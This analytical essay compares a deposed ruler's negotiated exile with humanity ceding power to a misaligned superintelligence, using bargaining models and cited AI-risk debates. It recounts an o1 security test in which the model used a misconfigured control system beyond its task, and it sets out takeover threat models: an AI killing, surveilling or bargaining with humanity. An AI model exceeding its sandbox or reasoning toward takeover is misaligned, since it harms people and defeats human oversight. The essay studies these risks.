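# Where the comparison between a deposed ruler's safe exit and humanity's handover to AI breaks down

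## What is a safe exit, and why compare it with handing power to AI?

A safe exit is a deal in which a ruler gives up power in return for safety. Usually the ruler moves abroad, but sometimes he stays at home under an amnesty. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera, and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric calls this kind of exile a "golden parachute".

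Some people who think about the future of AI hope for a similar bargain. If AI systems are about to become more powerful than humanity, perhaps humanity could give up power without a fight and live on in safety. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why exile deals work and how much of the explanation still applies when humanity hands power to an AI.

### Jammeh's departure from The Gambia

Yahya Jammeh seized power in The Gambia, a small West African country, in a 1994 coup and ruled for 22 years. On 1 December 2016 he unexpectedly lost an election to Adama Barrow but refused to step down. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the regional bloc, threatened to remove him by force. On 19 January 2017 Barrow took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and thousands of soldiers from Senegal and Nigeria crossed into The Gambia the same day, according to DW's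 *After decades in power, Jammeh leaves Gambia for exile* (2017). About 45,000 people had already fled to Senegal. While the troops waited to move on the capital, Banjul, the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania talked with Jammeh for hours. On 21 January he announced on state television that he would go, and that night he flew to Guinea and then into exile in Equatorial Guinea.

UNOWAS, the United Nations office for West Africa, published the terms in the *Joint Declaration by the ECOWAS, the AU and the UN*. ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN undertook to work with the new government to protect the safety and rights of Jammeh, his family and his officials. They would also work to prevent the seizure of property that lawfully belonged to him and to protect any country that took him in from sanctions. The declaration described his departure as temporary, and the three organisations would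 work to leave him free to come home whenever he chose. ECOWAS would halt its military operations.

All of these promises came from the three organisations, not from the new Gambian government, which would decide whether to prosecute Jammeh. Barrow set up a truth commission, which found that the state had killed 240 to 250 people under Jammeh, and his government said it would prosecute 70 people, including Jammeh. In October 2025, Jammeh told his followers that he would return the next month. The government replied that it would arrest him if he did, as African Insider (2025) reported, and said it was false that he had been promised immunity. According to the government statement in The Point's *Govt Jammeh free to return but not free from prosecution*, the only document from the time of his departure was the joint declaration, which nobody had signed.

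In October 2026 Jammeh was still in Equatorial Guinea. New Vision's *Gambian movement demands answers on ex-dictator's assets* (2026) adds that the United States was returning to The Gambia $2.5 million from the sale of a mansion that Jammeh and his wife had bought there with illicit funds. Barrow won a third term that December, according to ABC News' *President Adama Barrow secures controversial third term in Gambia's election* (2026). Jammeh has therefore lost the mansion and, in practice, the right to go home safely. He has kept his life and liberty for almost ten years, but that seems to be more because he lives in Equatorial Guinea than because of the declaration.

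### What a peaceful exit is worth

The bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, offers the usual explanation for why a side that expects to win would give the loser anything. It starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want.

Suppose control of a country is worth 100 to whoever holds it. The ruler has a 20% chance of winning a fight against his challenger, and each side would lose 15 in lives, money and damage. If they fight, the ruler expects 20% of 100, less 15, which is 5. The challenger expects 80% of 100, less 15, which is 65. These two figures are the disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if bargaining fails. They add up to 70, so a fight would destroy 30 that the two could have shared.

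The ruler should accept any exit worth more to him than 5. The challenger keeps 100 minus whatever it gives away, so it does better than fighting if it gives away less than 35. Any exit package worth between 5 and 35 to the ruler suits both.

The upper end of that range is the more important one here, because it says how generous a victor can be before war becomes the better choice. With the prize set at 100, the rule is:

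ceiling = the loser's chance of winning (in percentage points) + the victor's cost of fighting

In the example this is 20 + 15 = 35, because a deal spares the victor both the risk of losing and the cost of winning. The lower end is the loser's chance of winning minus its own cost of fighting, or 20 − 15 = 5.

Either part can make up most of the ceiling. Jammeh had little chance of beating the armies of Senegal and Nigeria, especially once his own army chief had said that Gambian soldiers would not fight them. But a battle for Banjul could still have killed many people, and the risk of those deaths, much more than any fear of defeat, probably made his neighbours willing to offer him terms.

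The calculation assumes that both sides judge the odds alike. Suppose the ruler wrongly believes that his chance of winning is 60%. He now expects 45 from a fight, so a challenger who will offer at most 35 cannot satisfy him. With these numbers, a deal is possible only if the ruler puts his chances at 50% or less. The calculation also makes the larger assumption that both sides will keep the agreement. The ruler gives up power at once, but his safety has to last for the rest of his life, and it depends on people who no longer have much reason to fear him. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot bind itself today to terms it will want to break once it is stronger.

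In one respect, though, the example makes a deal look harder than it is. It treats the exit package as a share of the prize, so the ruler gains exactly what the challenger gives up. Real packages are often worth more to the ruler than that. A house in a foreign capital and a decision not to pursue him may be worth a great deal to a man who otherwise expects prison, while his successors may give up almost nothing. The ceiling on what the victor will give up therefore doesn't limit what the exile gains.

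Abel Escribà-Folch's *El destino de los dictadores tras el poder* (2008) models what happens after a dictator falls or resigns. The new rulers can pardon him, kill him or move to punish him formally, by trial, prison or house arrest. If they move to punish him, he can submit, fight back or flee. If he fights, he wins with probability *w*. If he flees, a foreign country takes him in with probability *h* and otherwise sends him back.

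When *w* is very low, the new rulers punish him and he submits. When *w* is high enough, they pardon him because they dare not do anything else. At values in between, he is too strong to be jailed safely but too weak to force a pardon, so the new rulers do best by killing him. A very good chance of refuge can have the same result, since his successors may prefer a dead rival to one who is beyond the reach of their courts and might come back. Harsh treatment was the exception, however. Escribà-Folch counts about 14% of the dictators who gave way to democratic governments between 1946 and 2000 as having faced formal punishment, or 18% if killings are included.

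The two models are compatible because one describes a bargain made before the transfer of power and the other describes what happens without a bargain. But the second model shows that the ceiling formula should not be read too simply, since a little remaining strength gives the weaker side a little safety only if the stronger side would rather bargain with a threat than remove it.

### The same sum with an AI as the victor

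A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. In a handover, decisive control over the world passes from humans to AI systems, whether people choose it, drift into it or have it forced on them. A takeover is a handover that AI systems bring about against human wishes.

An AI can be misaligned even if nobody set out to build a hostile machine. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out that an AI acquires its goals indirectly, through training. A goal that looks right during training may turn out to be different when circumstances change. He adds that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, so an AI with a strange but harmless-sounding aim could end up competing with people for both.

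A handover doesn't require a takeover either. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people voluntarily granting AIs more and more power, until the AIs control the future and a growing share of its resources. On that account, this could happen even if developers succeed in making each AI serve its user. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise describes humanity giving up control to its own AIs without conflict, before superintelligence arrives.

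The comparison with exile fits best when an AI could probably seize control, humans could still make the attempt risky or damaging for the AI, and both sides might prefer settling to fighting. No author seems to have drawn the comparison directly, so it has to combine political scientists' research on what happens to fallen dictators with much newer work on bargaining between humans and AI systems.

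The newer literature does contain the central idea. An AI that expects to win a war with humanity would still use up resources fighting and might lose, and a settlement would avoid both problems. This argument requires only that the AI prefer more of what it wants to less, even if it is unkind and doesn't share human values. For roughly this reason, Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, expects that an AI with different goals from ours would rather negotiate than fight.

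*Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure for trading with partially misaligned AIs, gives a concrete example of the idea. An AI far more capable than humans estimates that it has a 99.9% chance of taking over. It would rather avoid the remaining risk, so it asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves the rest to humanity. *Agenda* acknowledges that people who receive such an offer have already failed catastrophically at alignment, but argues that 0.1% of the universe is far better than a war they would almost certainly lose.

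The arithmetic is the same as for the ruler. Suppose the prize is again 100, humanity has a 1% chance of winning, and war reduces the AI's payoff by 0.1. The AI can expect 99 − 0.1 = 98.9 from fighting, so it gains from any settlement in which it gives up less than 1.1.

| | Ruler and challenger | Humanity and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker side's chance of winning | 20% | 1% |
| Stronger side's cost of fighting | 15 | 0.1 |
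| What the stronger side expects from a fight | 65 | 98.9 |
| The most it would give up for a deal | 35 | 1.1 |

A ceiling of 1.1% is low, but people who like the comparison can fairly say that it might be enough. If the prize is everything an AI could ever reach in space, 1.1% of it is far more than humanity has ever owned. As with the ruler's house abroad, only what the AI gives up counts against the ceiling, and it might have to give up very little to keep humans alive compared with what their lives are worth to them. On the human side there is hardly any lower limit, because almost any terms would be better than a war that might kill everyone.

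So the argument is sound under these assumptions, since a deal exists that both sides prefer to war. But the AI would give at most 1.1, and it would have every reason to offer less. Both parts of that ceiling also shrink as the AI grows stronger. If humanity's chance of winning fell to one in ten thousand and the losses from the war to 0.001, the ceiling would be 0.011, a hundredth of what it was. Goldstein leaves AIs dramatically stronger than humans out of his model for a similar reason, comparing their position to that of people who step on ant-hills.

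Keeping the same human population alive would take a much larger share of what an AI wants if it cared only about the Earth, or needed the Earth first, than if it were dividing up galaxies. So we cannot tell from the percentages alone whether a settlement that keeps people alive fits under the ceiling.

### Five conditions for a working exile

The sum shows when a deal is worth making, but not whether anyone can make it or whether it will last. For exile, that depends on five further conditions, each of which has to be tested against humanity's handover to AI. The conditions do not all have to be equally strong. In Jammeh's case, the fourth condition was weak from the start, but the second has made up for it so far.

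1. The exile is cheap to keep and harmless once gone. Jammeh needed a plane and somewhere to live. Distance helped too: Africanews' *Gambians return home after Jammeh flies into exile* (2017) reported that the choice of Equatorial Guinea eased fears of his meddling in Gambian politics from nearby Guinea. He has not become entirely harmless. New Vision describes a large following at home that would probably vote as he advised. But influence of this sort is something an elected government can live with, and it is a long way from an army.

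2. A refuge lies outside the victor's reach. This is the *h* in Escribà-Folch's model, and it depends on a host, a third party that shelters the exile and can refuse to give him up. Morocco, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia had reportedly offered Jammeh asylum as well. Equatorial Guinea had particular attractions, as Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, explain. It is a dictatorship, so public anger at an unpopular guest carries less weight there, and it has not joined the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for atrocities. It has no extradition treaty with The Gambia either. When rulers cannot find such a place they may decide to fight on, and Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch give the example of Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who faced an arrest warrant from the court and fought to the death.

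3. The ruler chooses while he can still fight. What he brings to the table is leverage, the power to withhold something the other side needs or to impose a cost on it. Jammeh agreed to go when foreign troops were already in the country but had not yet entered the capital, and ECOWAS called off its operation as part of the same settlement. A few days later he might have had nothing left to trade. Choosing also takes somebody who can choose. Jammeh could decide to leave, announce it on television and board the plane, all within a day.

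4. The victor gains by keeping its word. After the ruler has gone, the threat that earned him his terms has gone with him, so the victor needs some other reason to honour them. It may want quiet at home, where the exile still has supporters. Mediators have a reason of their own, since they will have to persuade other rulers to leave in future, and a ruler who has watched earlier exiles end up in a cell will be harder to persuade. In The Gambia these reasons did not bind the new government very tightly. It maintains that it owes Jammeh no immunity and says that it will prosecute him if he returns.

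5. The victor shares human norms about promises. The parties in Banjul did not have to explain to one another what it means to give one's word, or what a former president would count as safety and dignity. The declaration could speak of "African hospitality" and expect every reader in the region to understand what a host owes a guest. Even the Gambian government's later refusal to protect Jammeh fits the pattern. It argued that it had never made the promise, which is an argument worth making only among people who think that a promise would have counted.

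## What changes when a whole species has to be spared, and not one ruler?

A deposed ruler is cheap to keep. He needs a house, some guards and an income, and he may have brought the money with him. Russia did not have to rearrange its economy to take in Bashar al-Assad, who fled from Syria to Moscow. He reportedly spends his time there on fine dining, luxury shopping and video games, according to Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026).

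Humanity would need food, land, breathable air and a stable temperature for about eight billion people, on a planet that the AI would be using too. Meeting those needs would take a large share of the Earth's resources, but a tiny share of everything an AI might one day reach in space. Much of the argument about whether a powerful AI would let people live is about which of these shares matters to the AI, and whether it would have any reason to give up the resources just because the share is small.

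### How much of the Earth people need

Bangladesh, the most crowded large country, has about 1,300 people per square kilometre. At that density, eight billion people would fill about 6.2 million square kilometres, or about 4% of all land and about 6% of habitable land (which excludes deserts, ice and bare rock). An online estimate of "over 5%" of the world's land is a little too high unless it refers to habitable land.

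Food takes up far more room than homes. Farming now uses about 34% of all land, or roughly 6,300 square metres per person, which is eight times the space each person would have at Bangladesh's density. People could manage with less, because much of the world's farmland is pasture, and Bangladesh grows most of its own rice despite its density. But changing what eight billion people eat and how they grow it would take years, and they would still need food during that time.

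In the earlier example, the AI would give up at most 1.1% of the prize. If the prize were the Earth's land, that share would hold about two billion people at Bangladesh's density. The 0.1% that *Agenda* imagines an AI leaving to humanity would be about the size of Bangladesh and would hold about 190 million. Neither share would come close to feeding everyone alive today.

Air and temperature are harder to divide than land. A new government can leave an exile alone in his villa and run the country as it likes, but heavy industry changes the climate for everybody. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Human energy use now adds about one part in 6,000 to the heat the Earth absorbs from sunlight. Growing by a factor of 600 takes only a little over nine doublings. If an AI's factories ran on nuclear power and used 600 times as much energy as humans do now, they would add about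 a tenth, and the planet would have to warm by 6 or 7°C to radiate the extra heat away.

In a reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano treats damage of this kind as a more important and more plausible danger than an AI that blocks out the Sun. Reserving a territory for humans would not protect them from such damage.

### Why the price looks tiny from space

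The case for optimism starts with the size of the Sun. Sunlight spreads out in all directions, so by the time it reaches the Earth it covers a sphere with a radius *d* of about 150 million kilometres. The Earth, with a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres, blocks only a small disc of that light:

Earth's share = π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 0.00000000045

An AI might one day surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). It could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and still collect all but about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy.

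An AI that spared humanity would probably lose more from delay than from lost sunlight. Keeping the planet livable would slightly delay its expansion into space, and because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are always moving out of reach. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. With such a delay, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. Christiano's guess is a delay of about a month and a total loss of between a billionth and a trillionth of those resources.

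| What people would need | What it would cost the AI |
|---|---|
| Homes at Bangladesh's density | About 4% of the Earth's land |
| Today's farmland | About 34% of the Earth's land |
| The sunlight that now reaches the Earth | About 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |
| A short delay in the AI's expansion | Less than 1 part in a billion of all it could ever reach |

An AI that spared humanity using as few resources as possible might do it in a way that many people would not count as being spared. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the rest of the planet. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their brains, would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of all resources.

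### Would a low price be a reason to pay?

Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. His example is the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion. One part in 2.2 billion of that is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he would never miss it. He might spend $77 on something, but that would be because he wanted it, and his wealth would explain very little of the decision.

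For the same reason, Yudkowsky thinks the size of the Sun doesn't matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth alone. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive in a much smaller solar system, but an AI that didn't care would have no reason to, however large the solar system was. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with a pile of forty-one stones, which you almost certainly don't keep in your house even though it would cost almost nothing.

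Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to rule out an AI that would be satisfied with far less than all the sunlight. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them more tenacious. His example is a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the secret text.

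That is good evidence of persistence at a task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want the entire output of a star. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one AI that would, as long as the others didn't stop it.

Readers raised several objections to the Arnault comparison when Yudkowsky's *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* appeared on the forum LessWrong. One was that Arnault has given away about $100 million, more than a million times $77. Other readers answered that Arnault picks his own causes, and that you cannot count on being one of them.

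Another objection was that Arnault couldn't afford to give $77 to everyone on Earth, which would cost over $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one humanity to look after. But others might also have a claim on the AI, such as all the earlier models that led up to it. Humans could reply that they started the process, but that would help them only if the AI thought it mattered.

The best objection changes the story. Suppose Arnault seized your company, which made $77 a year, and built it up until it made $170 billion a year. You then asked him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you wouldn't starve. Most people would expect him to agree. This is closer to humanity's position, since people would be asking to keep a planet they already live on. But we expect Arnault to agree because we know how people tend to feel about someone they have ruined, and the reader who proposed this version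 accepted that a superintelligence might not feel the same way.

### How much an AI would have to care

Nobody in this dispute thinks an AI would spare humanity just because doing so took few resources. Christiano argues that the fewer resources it takes, the less an AI would have to care, and that this makes a large difference. By his estimate, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. He thinks it overconfident to assume that an AI would care less than that about its makers. Soares disagrees. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

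Whether an AI that cared about humans a tiny bit would spare them depends on what caring a tiny bit means. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper likes apples, but he buys peaches every time rather than spending 1% of his money on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still destroy the Earth if that gained it one more galaxy. A galaxy may be a billionth of what the AI could reach, but it still contains something like a hundred billion stars.

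The author replied that *Notes* means a stronger kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a billionth of its resources for humanity no matter how rich it becomes. People often behave this way, and even those who judge actions mainly by their consequences would probably refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. Critics answered that an AI produced by training would not necessarily behave this way.

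The real disagreement seems to be about how an AI would decide what to leave for humans, and estimates of the resources needed to spare them cannot settle it. If an AI sets aside even a very small fixed share of its resources for humans, humanity probably survives the AI's expansion. If it instead puts each planet to whatever use it judges best, humanity survives only if that use of Earth is keeping humans on it.

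If sparing people takes so few resources that a faint wish to keep them alive is enough to save them, then a faint wish to do something else with the Earth could also be enough to kill them. An AI might want to turn this particular planet into a data centre, or to improve it by some standard that left no room for people. The optimists therefore need an AI that cares about people in particular and wants for them roughly what they want for themselves.

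### Why the early years are the most dangerous

The figure of a billionth applies only to an AI that can already reach the rest of the universe and can wait. No AI will begin in that position. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI will start on Earth, where the land, metals and energy that people use are a large share of what it can get.

Suppose an AI's industry grows in proportion to the land available to it, and it leaves today's farmland, about a third of that land, to humans. It then has two-thirds of the industry it could have had, and needs about 0.6 of a doubling to catch up. That puts it less than three weeks behind if its industry doubles every month, or seven months behind if it doubles every year. This probably overstates the loss, because the AI could build in deserts first.

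An AI with no rivals might easily accept a delay of a few days to spare humanity. An AI in a race could be destroyed because of that delay, since a competitor that took all the land would have 50% more industry. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Going a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a group, but it might decide which of them wins. Soares expects one AI to pull so far ahead that there is no long struggle over resources. If he is right, the race matters less, and humanity's survival depends on what that one AI wants.

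*Notes* lists two other ways an AI's slight concern for humans might fail to protect them. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it valued. Or it might never get round to helping. Large human organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, and an AI in the middle of a vast building programme might be no better.

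The early period is also when humanity would have the most to bargain with, because people could still damage data centres and power stations. An AI would have the most to gain from peace then, but sparing people would also take the largest share of its resources. Later, that share might fall to a billionth, but the gain from peace might shrink as much. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to cut its chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. It would then gain about as little by making peace as it lost by sparing people, so whether it spared them would depend on its own preferences.

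Rulers do not have this problem. Supporting Jammeh cost no more while he still had an army than after he left.

### The threat a loser leaves behind

A victor that spares the loser also has to worry that he will come back, and the evidence on exiled rulers suggests that this worry is reasonable. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *I'll Be Back?*, used their own dataset of leaders in exile to test whether countries with an exiled former leader have more civil conflicts, coups and protests. Because countries whose leaders flee are often in turmoil already, and that turmoil might continue even if the leader were dead, they also compared leaders who escaped into exile with leaders who were killed. In both tests, exiled leaders were linked to instability at home. The second test makes it more likely that the exiles were partly responsible, but it can't prove it, because a ruler with loyal friends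 may find it easier both to escape and to make trouble afterwards.

In *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022) followed 91 leaders who went into exile between 1970 and 2014. Almost half still had political influence at home, which the researchers counted only when supporters or the new government responded to what the exile did. A quarter continued to lead their parties. 58% went home, after more than six years on average, and 19% of those who returned led the state again.

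In their later article *Life after exile*, Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025) go further and conclude that most exiled leaders return and resume power. Going by the earlier figures, "power" must include lesser offices, because only about ten of the 91 became head of state again. More than 70% of the returns had the home government's permission, so the new rulers did not usually regard a returning exile as an emergency.

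Opponents of a government can also be dangerous from abroad. Good Authority reports that 31% of revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014 involved a challenger who had recently been in exile. Those revolutions lasted longer and killed more people, but were not necessarily more likely to succeed. Exiles who stayed near home made the fighting worse than those who settled far away did.

A spared humanity would be more dangerous than an exiled ruler. The exile leaves his army, treasury and ministries behind, while humanity would still have billions of people, including the engineers who knew how to build advanced AI. Soares considers this a sufficient reason for an AI to kill everyone, even if it had no use for the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first in a way that no human army could. He expects killing people to be easier than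 watching them all while they looked for ways around the surveillance.

The threat would also last longer. Jammeh's successors will stop worrying about him when he dies. Humans have children, so an AI would have to guard against them for as long as humanity existed. Over thousands of years, somebody might build an AI by a method the guards had not thought of.

An exiled ruler is dangerous mainly because he could rule again. He has supporters in the country, knows its politics, and faces rivals who are human beings much like him. After a handover, people would be much less of a threat, because they would be trying to take back the world from machines that thought faster and held nearly all the resources. The one real exception would be if people built a rival AI, but they would have to do so in secret and with a tiny fraction of the machines' computing power.

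Guarding against people might also take few resources. Another reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that several superintelligent police for every person would use little compared with the energy needed to keep that person alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise expects that an AI with a large enough lead could guard against humanity with only a fraction of the resources it had set aside for people.

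Both arguments seem right, but at different times. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have good reason to fear missiles, sabotage and a rival AI. Some readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* think such an AI would release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to do without people. The author replied that mass killing might provoke a stronger response, and that an AI might do better to gain power slowly and keep its human allies. Many coups are nearly bloodless for similar reasons. But people who seize a government usually want a population to govern, and an AI might have no use for one.

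Once an AI was far ahead, guarding humanity would take too few resources to explain killing it. But humanity may not survive the stage before that, when the AI is neither weak nor far ahead. Escribà-Folch's model of fallen dictators has the same dangerous middle range between weakness and strength.

### If the bargain fails

When an exile deal breaks down, the harm falls mainly on one man. If Jammeh went home and the Gambian government arrested him, he would go to prison, and other rulers would ask for better guarantees before giving up power. Exiled rulers come to harm less often than one might expect. Of the leaders in the data that Kubota and colleagues collected, about 25 died in exile, and assassins killed only two of them.

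If a bargain with humanity broke down, there might be nobody left to ask for better guarantees. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone, and that on average about half of all people would die. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. Both authors offer these rough personal estimates partly to argue against the view that extinction would be nearly certain. The estimates leave a good chance that many people would survive, but the survivors would live under AIs that held effectively all the power, and would have even less to bargain with than before.

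Suppose a deal had a 95% chance of holding. A ruler who would otherwise face a firing squad should accept it, and so should humanity if it were already facing a war it would almost certainly lose. But the ruler is risking only his own life, while for humanity the other 5% could mean the death of eight billion people and the end of the species. Those odds might justify accepting the deal once an AI was strong enough to offer it, but they would be a poor reason to build such an AI.

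## Is there any refuge that a victorious AI could not reach?

Yahya Jammeh left The Gambia with at least an unsigned declaration to protect him, but Bashar al-Assad of Syria and Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh fled without one as their governments fell. Courts at home have since sentenced both to death. They are alive because Assad is in Russia and Hasina is in India, so their cases show how much a host can protect a deposed ruler when the victor has promised nothing.

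### Two death sentences

Assad fled to Russia with his family in December 2024. On 11 August 2026 a criminal court in Damascus convicted him in his absence of murder, torture and crimes against humanity, according to Arab News' *Does Syria's death sentence for Bashar Assad bring justice any closer?* (2026). Syria and Russia have had an extradition treaty since 2022. But Singh explains in *Where is Bashar al-Assad?* (2026) that the treaty's terms on the death penalty and on trials held without the accused could make it much harder to extradite him.

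Russia also has a motive to give Assad up, because it wants to keep a military presence in Syria. The Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Россия отказалась выдавать Сирии Башара Асада, которого приговорили к смертной казни* (2026) describes a plan to turn Russia's old bases there into joint training and supply centres. Moscow hopes to settle the details by the end of 2026 and could presumably offer Assad in return for better terms. So far it has refused to hand him over, and Syria cannot take him from a nuclear power by force. Observador's *Rússia reitera recusa em entregar à Síria presidente deposto Bashar al-Assad* (2026) reports that in October a Russian deputy foreign minister called the decision to shelter him final, even as relations with Damascus improved.

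Hasina ruled Bangladesh for 15 years, until a student-led uprising drove her out on 5 August 2024. The United Nations reported that nearly 1,400 people died in the crackdown on the protests. In 2025 a Bangladeshi court sentenced her to death for ordering the crackdown, as Saaliq and Alam report in *Ousted Bangladeshi leader Sheikh Hasina to return from exile in December* (2026). Bangladesh has asked India to extradite her, but she is still there more than two years after she arrived.

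She now says she will give up that protection by going home on 16 December, the anniversary of Bangladesh's victory in its war of independence. AsiaOne's *Bangladesh's ousted leader Hasina plans to return home from exile* (2026) quotes a junior minister who said she could return only "in handcuffs or under strict surveillance". A prosecutor has said that she missed the deadline for an appeal and that nothing in law would stop her execution. The government has refused her a passport and not answered her request for a plane. On 3 December her spokesman said she would come anyway, "by any means", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hasina will return to Bangladesh 'by any means'*. *Bangladesh's Hasina* (2026) reported that two days later she was still vowing to return that month.

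Being abroad has saved Hasina before. In 1975, army officers killed her father, Bangladesh's first leader, and most of his family, but she and her sister survived because they were out of the country.

### Where deposed rulers go

Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch traced where every dictator who has gone into exile since 1946 went, and found that 52 countries had taken in at least one. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Argentina and France have taken in the most, at least five each. Dictators from developing countries very often choose the former colonial power, and they also favour countries that are nearby or have other ties to their own. They tend to avoid democracies, unless the democracy is a major power and an ally.

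Four of the five leading hosts of deposed rulers have nuclear weapons, so a small country's new government could hardly threaten them. But a host also has to remain willing to protect its guest. Charles Taylor of Liberia went to Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria came under foreign pressure to give him up, and by 2006 he was under arrest and on his way to an international court.

A deposed ruler also needs only one of the world's nearly 200 countries to take him in, and if one refuses he can ask another.

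### When refuge stopped being safe

In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, in London. No foreign state had arrested a leader for international crimes before. Krcmaric (2014), in *The Price of Justice*, treats the arrest as a natural experiment, because it surprised rulers everywhere and probably had nothing to do with how likely any of them was to lose power. If fear of prosecution keeps rulers from leaving, the arrest should have changed the choices of those who had presided over atrocities, whom Krcmaric calls "culpable", and made little difference to the rest.

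The published version, Krcmaric's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), reports that culpable leaders used to go into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders, but are now about six times less likely than other leaders to do so.

This is good evidence because it compares the two groups. The end of the Cold War also gave the superpowers less reason to take in fallen allies, but that should have made exile harder for every ruler, and Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch found that leaders without atrocities on their record still went into exile as often as before. The figure of six is probably rough, because only about two leaders a year go into exile. The comparison can't separate the effect of Pinochet's arrest from that of other changes of the time, such as the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, which governments had adopted three months earlier. But each of those changes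 made a foreign refuge less safe for rulers who had committed atrocities.

Researchers disagree about whether such prosecutions prolong wars. In a model by the political scientist Michael Gilligan, the court does not extend brutal dictators' time in power. Krcmaric replies that Gilligan assumes a host can shelter a fugitive without penalty, when powerful democracies can penalize it. A ruler who expects his host to give in to such pressure has more reason to fight on. Idi Amin fled quickly from an advancing army in 1979, but Gaddafi stayed and fought in 2011 even though several countries offered him sanctuary.

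Assad only partly fits the pattern, because he eventually left Syria. But he fought a civil war for more than 13 years first, and he fled to Russia, a nuclear power that is not a member of the International Criminal Court.

Exile avoids the commitment problem because the loser does not have to trust the victor once he is out of reach. When punishment can reach more refuges, the rulers with the most to fear stop accepting exile. An AI that could reach people anywhere would face an extreme form of this problem, because it could promise humanity safety but could not offer the distance that protects Jammeh. People who did not trust the promise would have more reason to fight, even at very bad odds.

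### Hiding is not the same as having a host

Russia is strong enough to refuse to hand Assad over to Syria, and so far it has chosen to refuse. A host sheltering humanity from a superintelligence would also need to be strong enough to refuse it, and would need a reason to keep refusing for as long as there were people to protect. A bunker or a remote valley cannot resist an AI, so it protects people only while the AI cannot find them or does not look.

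Bunkers make sense against a nuclear winter or a pandemic, because those dangers eventually pass and do not search for survivors. A thousand people could store enough dry food for ten years, about 2,000 tonnes, in a space roughly the size of an Olympic swimming pool. But an AI could wait much longer than ten years. It could also search purchase records for anyone who had bought that much food, or the pumps and concrete for a bunker. Even a bunker that left no records would give off heat, about 100 kilowatts from the bodies of a thousand people alone.

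Remote places would be poor refuges too. Putting one camera on every square kilometre of the Earth's land would take about 150 million cameras, and factories already make around a billion smartphones a year, most with several cameras each. People in the far north or deep in a forest would also share the AI's air and climate.

A few small groups live almost without outside contact today. The best known are the Sentinelese, on an island in the Bay of Bengal. The Indian navy could land there at any time, and the islanders remain isolated because India forbids visits. If an AI left a remote group of people alone, they would have a reserve rather than a refuge, because their isolation would last only as long as the AI allowed it.

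### Could people outrun an AI in space?

In 2012 Elon Musk showed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, around SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said that a colony on Mars would let humanity escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk reportedly had no answer, and he soon invested in DeepMind. The story comes from a New York Times history of OpenAI, which Gizmodo and Business Insider retell. The conversation was private, so the exact words may be wrong, but Hassabis's objection can be judged without them.

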